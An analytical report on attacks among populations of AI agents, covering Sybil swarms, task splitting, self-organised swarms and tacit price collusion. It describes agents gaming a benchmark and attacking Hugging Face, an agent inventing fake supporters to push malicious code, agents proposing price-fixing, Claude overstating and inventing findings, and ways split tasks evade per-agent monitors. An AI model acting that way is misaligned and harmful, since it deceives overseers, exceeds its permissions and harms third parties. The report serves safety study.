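# Attacks on populations of AI agents: swarms, collusion, reputation poisoning and delegation laundering

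## What makes an attack an attack on a population of agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions with software tools, over several steps and with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. As more people and organisations run agents, the agents message, rate, pay and delegate to one another, and an attacker can then target these interactions as well as individual agents. This report covers attacks on the interactions.

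An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running code or moving money, and memory is whatever the surrounding software stores and later feeds back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as input for the next plan. The principal's instructions and the material the agent fetches from outside therefore reach the model by much the same route. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its principal had given them.

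Larger jobs often involve several agents. An orchestrator breaks a goal into parts and hands them to sub-agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes sub-agents that carry out the parts, called executors, from those that check the results, called verifiers. Two protocols handle much of the communication in these systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, is a standard interface between agents and external tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. Agents can also affect each other without a protocol, for instance when two of them edit the same calendar.

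### The test

A population-level attack succeeds only through interaction among several agents or identities. The test is to run one of the agents alone, with the same model, tools and instructions, and see whether the attack still works. If it does, the flaw lies in that agent, and its owner could have found it before deploying the agent. If the attack works only when other agents, or accounts posing as other agents, are present, testing the one agent would not have revealed it.

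We can expect attacks of this kind because agents that are each safe alone can make up an unsafe system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls this property non-compositionality. Reid and colleagues call the practical consequence the "single-agent evaluation gap", where such a system fails in use through dynamics that no agent-level evaluation can detect.

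Plain prompt injection is an attack on individual agents, even when it succeeds against many of them. Suppose a principal asks an agent to summarise a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction to forward the principal's files. A tester can reproduce the whole attack with one agent and one page, however many other agents read the same page. The attack becomes population-level if the hidden text also tells the agent to pass it on to other agents. A tester could still find each infection by examining one agent, but would need more than one agent to observe the spread.

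Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a clearer case, an attack that the company's researchers staged on their own agents. The testers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account wrote to the same agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. An agent that prudently checked with a second source was therefore asking the attacker again, and many agents handed over private information. Without the other two accounts, the agent would have received only an unsupported request from a stranger. The attack passes the test even though a single party ran all three accounts, because the victim only has to see several identities, whether or not different people control them.

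Microsoft Research asserts that none of its case studies can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation, but it reports no trial in which one account made the same request alone. Some of the agents that complied might have complied with one polite stranger. The way the attack is built makes it plausible that the extra accounts made it succeed, but the reported results don't measure their effect. Testing an agent in isolation also has to mean testing it without other parties in the exchange, however few programs are running. A tester could script three senders and run them against one agent in a laboratory, and the attack would presumably work there too, but the script would then be supplying the population.

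A comparison with the missing control exists for a different attack. Jones and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, tried to obtain vulnerable code from Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but strict about refusing, and a weaker, "jailbroken" Llama 2 70B, which had no working safeguards. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the attacker gave the difficult but innocent-looking subtasks to Claude and the objectionable ones to Llama, the rate rose to 43%. Both models are now old. This is also a marginal case of a population, since the attacker decided which model did what and the two need not have dealt with each other. Still, the experiment provides the right kind of evidence because it compares the same task with and without the combination.

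An event can pass the test without an attacker. For example, one agent in a chain might misread a sales figure, a second might accept the figure as valid input, and a third might order stock based on it. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. If a competitor had planted the wrong figure, every later step would have run the same way. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a slower version, which they compare to the game of telephone. The orchestrator's goal shifts a little at each handover until the executor completes an action that nobody asked for, even though no input was malicious.

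Intent still matters when choosing a fix. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose that analysts record the source of intent separately, since harmful behaviour may come from a human operator's goal, from what a model learned in training, or from a mixture of the two, where a human sets the aim and the agents work out the rest. The damage can look identical in each case, but stricter access controls help only against the operator, and a badly chosen training objective needs a different fix. An accident is good evidence that a mechanism exists, but weaker evidence that an attacker could trigger it at will.

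### What each pattern exploits

No agent can check everything, so each assumes that some things are what they seem. The attack patterns differ in which of these assumptions the attacker exploits.

Swarms and collusion exploit the assumption that agents act independently. A swarm is a set of agents or identities whose actions serve one aim. A limit on what each account may do offers little protection against someone who controls a hundred accounts. Security researchers use the term Sybil identities for accounts that look independent but have one controller. In collusion, parties who are supposed to make separate decisions coordinate to benefit themselves and harm others, as when a verifier approves whatever its executor produces.

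A cascade of false belief exploits how agents weigh evidence: an agent counts agreement among its peers as support for a claim, although the peers may only have copied one another. In a cascade of norms, agents copy what others do or permit, which need not involve any factual claim. Reputation poisoning falsely raises or lowers the ratings agents use to decide whom to trust. Reciprocal spam and attention arbitrage exploit an agent's finite capacity to read, which costs its principal money, while the text to fill it costs almost nothing to produce.

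An attack on a monoculture, where many agents rely on one model, protocol or service, exploits a flaw they share. It fits the test awkwardly because a tester can find that flaw in a single agent. But testing one agent won't show that all the others will fail at the same moment, or that an agent assigned to check another's work has the same blind spot.

Delegation laundering exploits authority. A request passes through several agents until it appears to carry a permission that its originator never had.

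Of these names, "attention arbitrage" and "delegation laundering" in particular are not settled terms. Neither appears in the glossary of Reid and colleagues or among the threat classes in the other two taxonomies compared below. Delegation laundering closely resembles an attack with an established name, the confused deputy, in which an agent without a permission persuades an agent that has it to act on its behalf. These works contain no established term for anything similarly close to attention arbitrage.

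The published taxonomies divide the field differently because they serve different purposes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list ten classes of threat and say that other arrangements would work as well. They include threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have seen in practice, such as robots that feed false sensor data to a fleet. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose additions to a guide from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used advice on software security. They name 17 classes and judge that the guide omits ten of them and covers seven only in part. Reid and colleagues sort first by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. Theirs is the most useful of the three taxonomies for deciding who can act on a risk, but it puts less weight on how an attacker proceeds.

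The table sets the nearest entries side by side. The matches are approximate.

| Pattern | Exploits | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms | Independence | Swarm attacks | Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | Sybil attack |
| Collusion | Independence | Collusion and exfiltration | Emergent collusion | Algorithmic collusion |
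| Cascades of false belief | Evidence | Cascade attacks | Hallucinated inference | False consensus |
| Cascades of norms | Imitation | No close match | No close match | Emergent-norm formation and lock-in |
| Reputation poisoning | Ratings | Exploitation, in part | No close match | Infrastructure exposure, in part |
| Reciprocal spam, attention arbitrage | Attention | Exploitation, in part | No close match | Shared resource management failure, in part |
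| Monoculture | Sameness | No close match | Multi-agent backdoors, in part | Model monoculture |
| Delegation laundering | Authority | No close match | Unsafe delegation escalation | Confused deputy |

Collusion and false belief have counterparts in every taxonomy, while attacks on ratings and attention have the fewest. One likely reason, at least for the OWASP extension, is that it starts from teams with fixed roles, where an executor does not have to compete with strangers to be chosen.

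### Two places where agents meet

Evidence about populations of agents is scarce partly because such populations are new. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with Australian and other industry representatives that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but seldom connected them by design. The main exception they identified was coding assistants that start their own helpers. Much of what researchers know about larger groups therefore comes from test platforms and from services that hobbyists use.

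The first is the internal platform on which Microsoft Research staged the attacks it published in April 2026. It held more than 100 agents, each representing a human principal. They ran on several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of the GPT-5 class). The agents were always on. A timer, which the researchers call a heartbeat, woke each one every few minutes. Each agent also kept a lasting record of its past dealings. The agents could post, comment and vote in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay one another from a wallet and trade in a marketplace.

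The platform also had some basic protections. Votes counted toward an agent's reputation score, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and their tool use was limited. By the time the attacks began, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built relationships and reputations that a newly assembled test group would lack.

This set-up is very useful for studying attacks because the researchers knew who had started each one and could check agents' reports about themselves against system logs. It also has the weaknesses of a case study. All the agents ran on models from one company. The published account describes selected attacks, from a self-spreading message to a smear campaign, but mostly gives no success rates. The only result given for the three false auditors is that "many agents complied". The account can show that an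 attack is possible on such a platform, but it gives little idea of how often one would succeed elsewhere.

The other setting, Moltbook, is much larger. It is a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026 and, in principle, admits only AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents with a persistent identity. One file sets an agent's personality, and another, provided by Moltbook, sets how it behaves on the site and suggests posts, such as something the agent had helped "your human" with that day. Here too, a heartbeat wakes the agent, every four hours or more, to read, decide whether to post, and go dormant again.

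Within days, agents on the site were discussing their own consciousness, announcing a religion built around crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. People could steer the accounts, so the posts were not necessarily the emergent machine behaviour that commentators took them for. An operator could prompt an agent to post anything, and Li recounts that anyone holding an account's key could post in its name directly. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, counted roughly 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Analysts at the Network Contagion Research Institute had concluded that the authorship of posts was "fundamentally ambiguous".

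Li tried to do better than that by looking at timing. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a human who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the time between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

Two accounts might each post five times, one with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours and the other with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours. Both gaps average four hours, but the first account has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2 and the second has one above 1.5. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting, values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and values in between as unclear. Li excluded comments because an agent may answer a mention at once, whatever its schedule.

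The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of 55,932 agents, only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the method. Among those, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell between. Li traced six viral themes to their earliest appearance on the site, and none began with a clearly regular account. Three (consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular accounts. The anti-human manifestos came from an account in the middle band, and Li counts them as human-driven because their share of posts fell about sevenfold after an outage. Writing about "my human" matched the site's own suggestions, and claims of a secret language stayed unresolved.

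These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. There was no set of posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the method against, and the excluded 82% of authors may behave differently. An operator can write promotional instructions once and let the heartbeat publish them on schedule, which makes human-directed content look autonomous by its timing. Irregular gaps can also come from unreliable hosting. Simple markers of promotional or task-driven content, which one might expect to accompany human steering, were not significantly associated with the timing classes.

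Li therefore relies on the outage, but gives contradictory accounts of who returned first. When the site came back, every agent's login token was void and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as proof that the human-run accounts returned first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share of active accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before the humans did. The two figures could both be right, since they cover different periods. It is also unclear which order the theory predicts, because an agent on a timer also needed somebody to log it in again. The length of the outage is uncertain too, since Li puts it at 44 hours but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours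 apart.

The 54.8% is an estimate of how many of the busier accounts posted irregularly. Human prompting is the most likely cause, but not the only possible one. The broader doubt about Moltbook does not depend on this estimate, because people could post as agents, had reasons to, and outside observers mostly cannot tell when they did. That weakens any claim that a belief or custom spread among agents there on its own. It weakens evidence of manipulation less, because one operator who runs hundreds of accounts has a swarm even if the accounts never act on their own.

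## Swarms: many agents or identities serving one aim

People use the word "swarm" for three different arrangements. In the first, one party acts under many names, as when an operator runs hundreds of Moltbook accounts. In the second, an operator directs many agents that run separately and gives each a share of the work. In the third, agents find one another and start to cooperate without being told to. A defender can stop the first two kinds by finding the operator, but the third kind doesn't have one.

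### One party under many names

The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" in a 2002 paper of that name about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store copies of one another's files. Keeping a file on five machines protects it only if the five don't all belong to the same person. But a computer on such a network receives nothing from the others except messages, and one machine can send messages under as many names as its owner likes.

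Douceur considered two remedies. A trusted authority can certify that each name belongs to a different party. Without an authority, participants can demand that every name prove it commands some resource, such as computing power, that one party would struggle to supply many times over. He showed that the resource test is weak. It has to be easy enough for the poorest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it for

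g = ⌊ρ⌋

names, meaning ρ rounded down. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass it for one name after another with the same machine, and g has no upper bound. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough accepted names can vouch for the rest. Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing.

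A cost per identity limits how many identities an attacker can afford, but it doesn't prove that two identities belong to different parties. Suppose a forum lets each agent post once every 30 minutes, as Microsoft's test platform did. One account can make 48 posts a day, so someone with 100 accounts can make 4,800 without breaking the rule. If the forum required a $5 deposit per account, those 100 accounts would cost $500. That would deter an advertiser who expects to earn $200 from them, but not a fraudster who expects to earn $50,000.

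An authority could do better by certifying principals instead of agents, since one principal may have good reasons to run many agents. The forum could then apply its limit to each principal. This only moves the problem to the authority, which has to detect borrowed and stolen identities. Everyone also has to trust the authority.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that invented identities of this kind without instructions to do so. In July 2026, the institute was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge when an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

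AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would invent supporters for itself. The conditions were also unusual. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

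*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes this as agents coordinating to pressure the maintainer, but by AISI's account one agent played all the parts. AISI did find cooperation between agents elsewhere in the test, where one agent left public offers to collaborate and later agents used accounts it had left behind. The fake supporters would not have swayed a reviewer who looked only at whether the code was safe. But this protection relies on an alert reviewer, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

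### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

An operator can use real agents to conceal what a job is for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

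The group built its software around Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude broke the operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, because security professionals do the same things when a client hires them to test its defences. The instances that did the work never received the wider plan. The group's software tracked progress and combined the results.

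Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic bases its estimate on the pace and volume of requests in its own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to verify whatever it claimed to have obtained.

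It is hard to tell how much the splitting contributed, because the operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic calls this pretence the key to getting started, and it reports no comparison of the pretence alone with the splitting alone. The experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier is better evidence that splitting works, because it tested the same job with and without splitting.

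Splitting a task may not require several agents. A patient attacker could give the pieces to a single agent in separate sessions, and if the agent kept no memory between sessions, it would be no better able to see the pattern than several agents would be. Using many agents is a fast way to get the separate contexts the attacker needs.

A monitor that reads one agent's activity at a time will miss a split task because, like the agent, it sees only one piece. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues that demonstrates this failure, and knows of no current monitoring protocol that works differently. A provider can connect the sessions of one account, but an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts or providers. Anthropic, for example, could see only the part of the operation that used Claude, though it eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long.

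Anthropic said in September 2026 that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly let AI carry out large parts of their attacks, often under human oversight, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### Agents that organised themselves

The clearest case of a swarm without an operator began in an OpenAI test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

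OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents exploit software flaws, and intended each to work alone. Perhaps 30–40% of the test's targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on those targets looked for other ways to pass, noticed other agents running alongside them and began leaving messages for one another.

The main message board started late on 8 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July the group targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find clues about how the test worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and on 13 July Hugging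 Face shut out the rest.

An agent with a large budget arrived on 9 July. The agent that had started the board had the same task and gave the newcomer a file of notes. The newcomer then became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents passed some of these on. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about one in six to almost half.

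The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that risked their own tasks but would inform the group. During the attack, agents specialised in particular "lanes", which a few of them assigned to the others. They also developed conventions such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another. These sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Agents used the board more to share information than to direct one another. About 37,000 messages contained information or ideas and 19,000 contained questions or requests, while fewer than 4,000 were for explicit coordination.

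On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Each published a key beside its name, so others could check that later messages came from whoever held that key. This did not solve Douceur's problem, because one agent could still publish two keys under two names, so the signatures could not prove that two senders were different agents.

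Wijk and colleagues had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, received the data from the company under investigation and could not run the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI could redact the published account, although the investigators state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The records were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators found mistakes in its work and warn that it may have made the attackers look more coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

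The swarm was also a selected group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but these 533 were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. We therefore can't infer from the 90% figure how an ordinary agent would react to an invitation from such a group.

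A second set of messages came to light in September. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by a group of independent researchers, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks, and many received questions that others had already answered. They first posted useful links on 24 May. From 16 June they traded answers openly, making about 13,000 edits in seven days, and on 22 June they stopped almost entirely.

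The attribution to OpenAI is likely but unconfirmed. Many of the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have typed. The network addresses are better evidence, because 98.5% of the apparent agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and a web-reading tool that OpenAI operates usually opened the same pages within minutes. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and said it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report. The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not their reasoning. They counted more than 3,700 names, but one agent may have used several, so the number of agents is unknown.

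### What the numbers add

The obvious advantage of using many agents is that a hundred of them can try a hundred approaches at once. This saves time but may not reduce the total work. Anderson relays an Anthropic experiment that compared a coordinated swarm with agents working independently, each on its own section of a program. The two found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of text processed. The experiment didn't test a real attack, where Anderson plausibly argues that coordination would help more because an attacker has to act before the defenders respond and may need to combine weaknesses found in different places.

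By dividing labour, a group of agents can sometimes do work that a lone agent couldn't. In the OpenAI case, some experiments could easily end the run of the agent that tried them, so only a group could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents probably would not have reached. They also note that the agents did not find the general shortcut they were looking for during the period, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. There was no comparison group of agents without a message board.

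A swarm can also carry on when members fail. On the OpenAI board, when the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown for objections and took over. A swarm can also replace deleted work faster than it is removed. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that at the peak on DSEwiki, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created roughly 400. But a swarm with no operator can still depend on a few members. The agents that stopped early on 12 July included all 11 that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Since many ordinary members stopped at the same time, we can't tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

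Using many identities also lets an attacker make support look independent. The fake supporters in the AISI case were meant to do this, and other attackers invent witnesses or ratings for the same purpose. This advantage takes less effort to gain than the others because the extra identities only have to agree.

### The argument about influence swarms

Apparent independence could matter most when a swarm is used for political influence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm narrowly, as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. This definition excludes a set of accounts that repost one message on a schedule, which would count as a swarm in the broader sense used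 so far.

Schroeder and colleagues start with the limits of human labour. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a propaganda operation on Twitter in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues interpret these measurements as an illustration of how cost and slow iteration hold back human operators, but a larger operation might have reached much the same users and persuaded no more of them. They reply in part that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, but a lack of effect on opinions and turnout is no evidence that it succeeded.

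The next premise, which has the best support, is that language models remove the labour limit by producing persuasive and varied text with little human work. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and others in which people rated generated falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by humans. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up concerned mainly with Africa, adds some evidence from outside the laboratory. It cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility in a survey experiment. These findings are about writing, however, and do not show that the campaign operated as a swarm.

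The argument also depends on software that can use cheap text to run a coordinated population of personas. One operator would run thousands of them, and they would map communities, vary their habits to escape detection, test different messages and stay active around the clock. The components exist, but Schroeder and colleagues mostly use "could" or "may" when they describe what the combination would do.

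To change minds, the personas must also convince people that many others independently agree. Schroeder and colleagues hold that citizens update their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Psychologists have long known that people respond to apparent majorities. But nobody has shown how far a network of AI personas would move voters who also have friends, newspapers and settled loyalties, and the null result from 2016 suggests caution. The last premise is that platforms won't stop the swarms, because fake accounts inflate the engagement that earns platforms money. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that platforms would also lose money if users left, so they have a reason to intervene before that happens.

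The harms to elections and institutions follow only if all of these premises hold, and the 2025 paper presents those harms as conditional. The follow-up finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. It ranks AI-enabled operations in four levels. At the first level, people use models to write or translate. At the second, people direct a set of distinct personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

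Most known cases are at the lower levels. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help with work reports, so a human organisation was evidently behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says such actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Candid.Technology describes a commercial operation that comes closer to the third level. It ran more than 100 personas, and Claude decided when each would comment, like or share. In the follow-up, Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations like this one, in which people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, to appear well before fully autonomous ones.

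As a defence, the 2025 paper recommends looking for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. Such detectors search for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Personas that vary their wording and timing are harder to catch, and a genuine protest can look suspicious because many people post about the same thing at once. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, and don't claim that platforms can keep them out. Douceur's result suggests a similar limit where no authority certifies identities.

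### Are a thousand copies of one model many agents or one?

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. A thousand programs that share one set of learned parameters may not count as a population.

In some ways they were clearly many agents. Each had its own task, budget and record of events, and what one learned did not reach another until somebody posted it. The coordinator that took over on 9 July had the same task as its predecessor but still needed the notes. Agents overwrote one another's work, complained about it and mistook one another's identities. One agent could also stop while the others continued. Each copy therefore counts as a separate agent when estimating how many attempts an attacker can make or how many processes a defender has to shut down.

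As judges of a question, they are far fewer. Suppose we average the estimates of n copies whose errors are equally large, and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ. The average is then as accurate as that of

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a thousand copies and a correlation of 0.1, n_eff is about 10. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 2. Nobody has measured ρ for the agents in these incidents, and it would differ from task to task, but a vote among copies deserves much less weight than its size suggests.

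The history of the message boards also supports treating the copies as similar. OpenAI's agents had used an earlier board in June. On 6 July the company replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. Within two days, newly launched agents that could not have read those messages had built another board. The simplest explanation is that agents with similar training, facing a similar obstacle, came up with the same idea again.

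Anderson suggests that the whole swarm could be treated as one agent, which may be less well behaved than its members. Some commentators have instead called the agents a "civilisation". According to AFP, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the term distracts from an avoidable failure of security and governance. Neither description is needed to identify a swarm. A thousand copies of an agent are a swarm if an operator coordinates them or they coordinate with one another, whatever model they run on. If they all make the same mistake without any coordination, they only share a flaw.

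## Collusion between agents

Two or more parties collude when others expect them to act independently but they coordinate instead, and they gain by it while somebody else loses. Agents that share a flaw but do not coordinate are not colluding.

Suppose a city asks the agents of two builders for separate bids to repair a bridge. Either builder would do the job for $1 million. The agents collude by agreeing that one will bid $1.5 million and the other $1.4 million, and that they will swap roles next time. The city believes it has two competing offers and overpays. If the builders openly submitted a joint bid, they would be cooperating, because the city would know it had only one offer. If one firm secretly owned both builders, the second bidder would be a Sybil identity for the same party. And if both bids rose because steel had become more expensive, they would move together much as they do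 in a cartel, but without any coordination.

Agents with the same owner can collude against that owner. For example, a company's executor and verifier might arrange to pass bad work so that both score well. The bridge example is different because the single owner directs the coordination and profits from it.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds that the parties must coordinate secretly. This requirement fits the builders but excludes two petrol stations that openly watch each other's signs and keep prices high. Ren and colleagues would presumably want to include the petrol stations too, since they accept that collusion can be tacit.

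In explicit collusion, the parties exchange proposals or instructions. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays an example from Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending businesses. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Agents can also hide such messages inside ordinary-looking text, which makes the collusion harder to detect. In tacit collusion, the parties exchange no messages, and each adjusts its behavior after watching what the others do.

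### Why rivals can keep prices high without talking

Economists explain tacit collusion with a repeated pricing game. Two sellers offer the same product, and customers buy from whoever is cheaper. At the monopoly price, the sellers earn $100 a day together, or $50 each. Either could cut its price by a cent and take almost the whole $100. But the other would sell at cost from the next day on, and neither would earn anything after that.

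Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much a seller cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient seller has a high one. Colluding for ever is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 ÷ (1 − δ)

while undercutting is worth 100 once. Colluding is at least as good when 50 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1/2. With n sellers, each one's share falls to 100 ÷ n, but an undercutter can still take the whole 100. The condition becomes

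δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

so three sellers need a discount factor of at least 2/3, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

These thresholds are easy to meet when prices change often. At 5% annual interest, a seller that sets prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, which would satisfy the condition even with thousands of sellers. Thousands of sellers rarely collude, so something other than impatience must stop them. To collude, they have to settle on a price without discussing it and notice when somebody undercuts it. Meeting the condition also means only that collusion can last once it exists, and selling at cost for ever is an equally stable outcome of the same game.

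Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add imperfect detection to a game of this kind. If a rival notices an undercut with probability ρ, their formula gives a threshold for the two sellers above of

δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + ρ)

The threshold is still 1/2 when rivals see every price cut, but it rises to about 0.91 when they notice only one in ten. Better information about competitors' prices therefore makes collusion easier to sustain, even though it might seem to help competition.

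### Pricing experiments

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that software could reach such outcomes by itself. They used Q-learning, a method much simpler than a language model. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices in the previous round, and updated the table as results came in. The sellers had a cost of $1 per unit and offered slightly different products, so a small price cut did not win every customer. The competitive price, which two sellers would charge if each maximised its profit for a single round, was about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about $1.92.

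The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several rounds. But they learned slowly. In these experiments, learning usually counts as finished only when no program's preferred price has changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that such long training is expensive and that competitors can exploit the resulting program, so it was doubtful whether real firms would use one.

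Language models are already trained before they enter a market. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention that the rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. One ended with a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level under both, but the profit warning led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. They report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2,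 a much more capable model.

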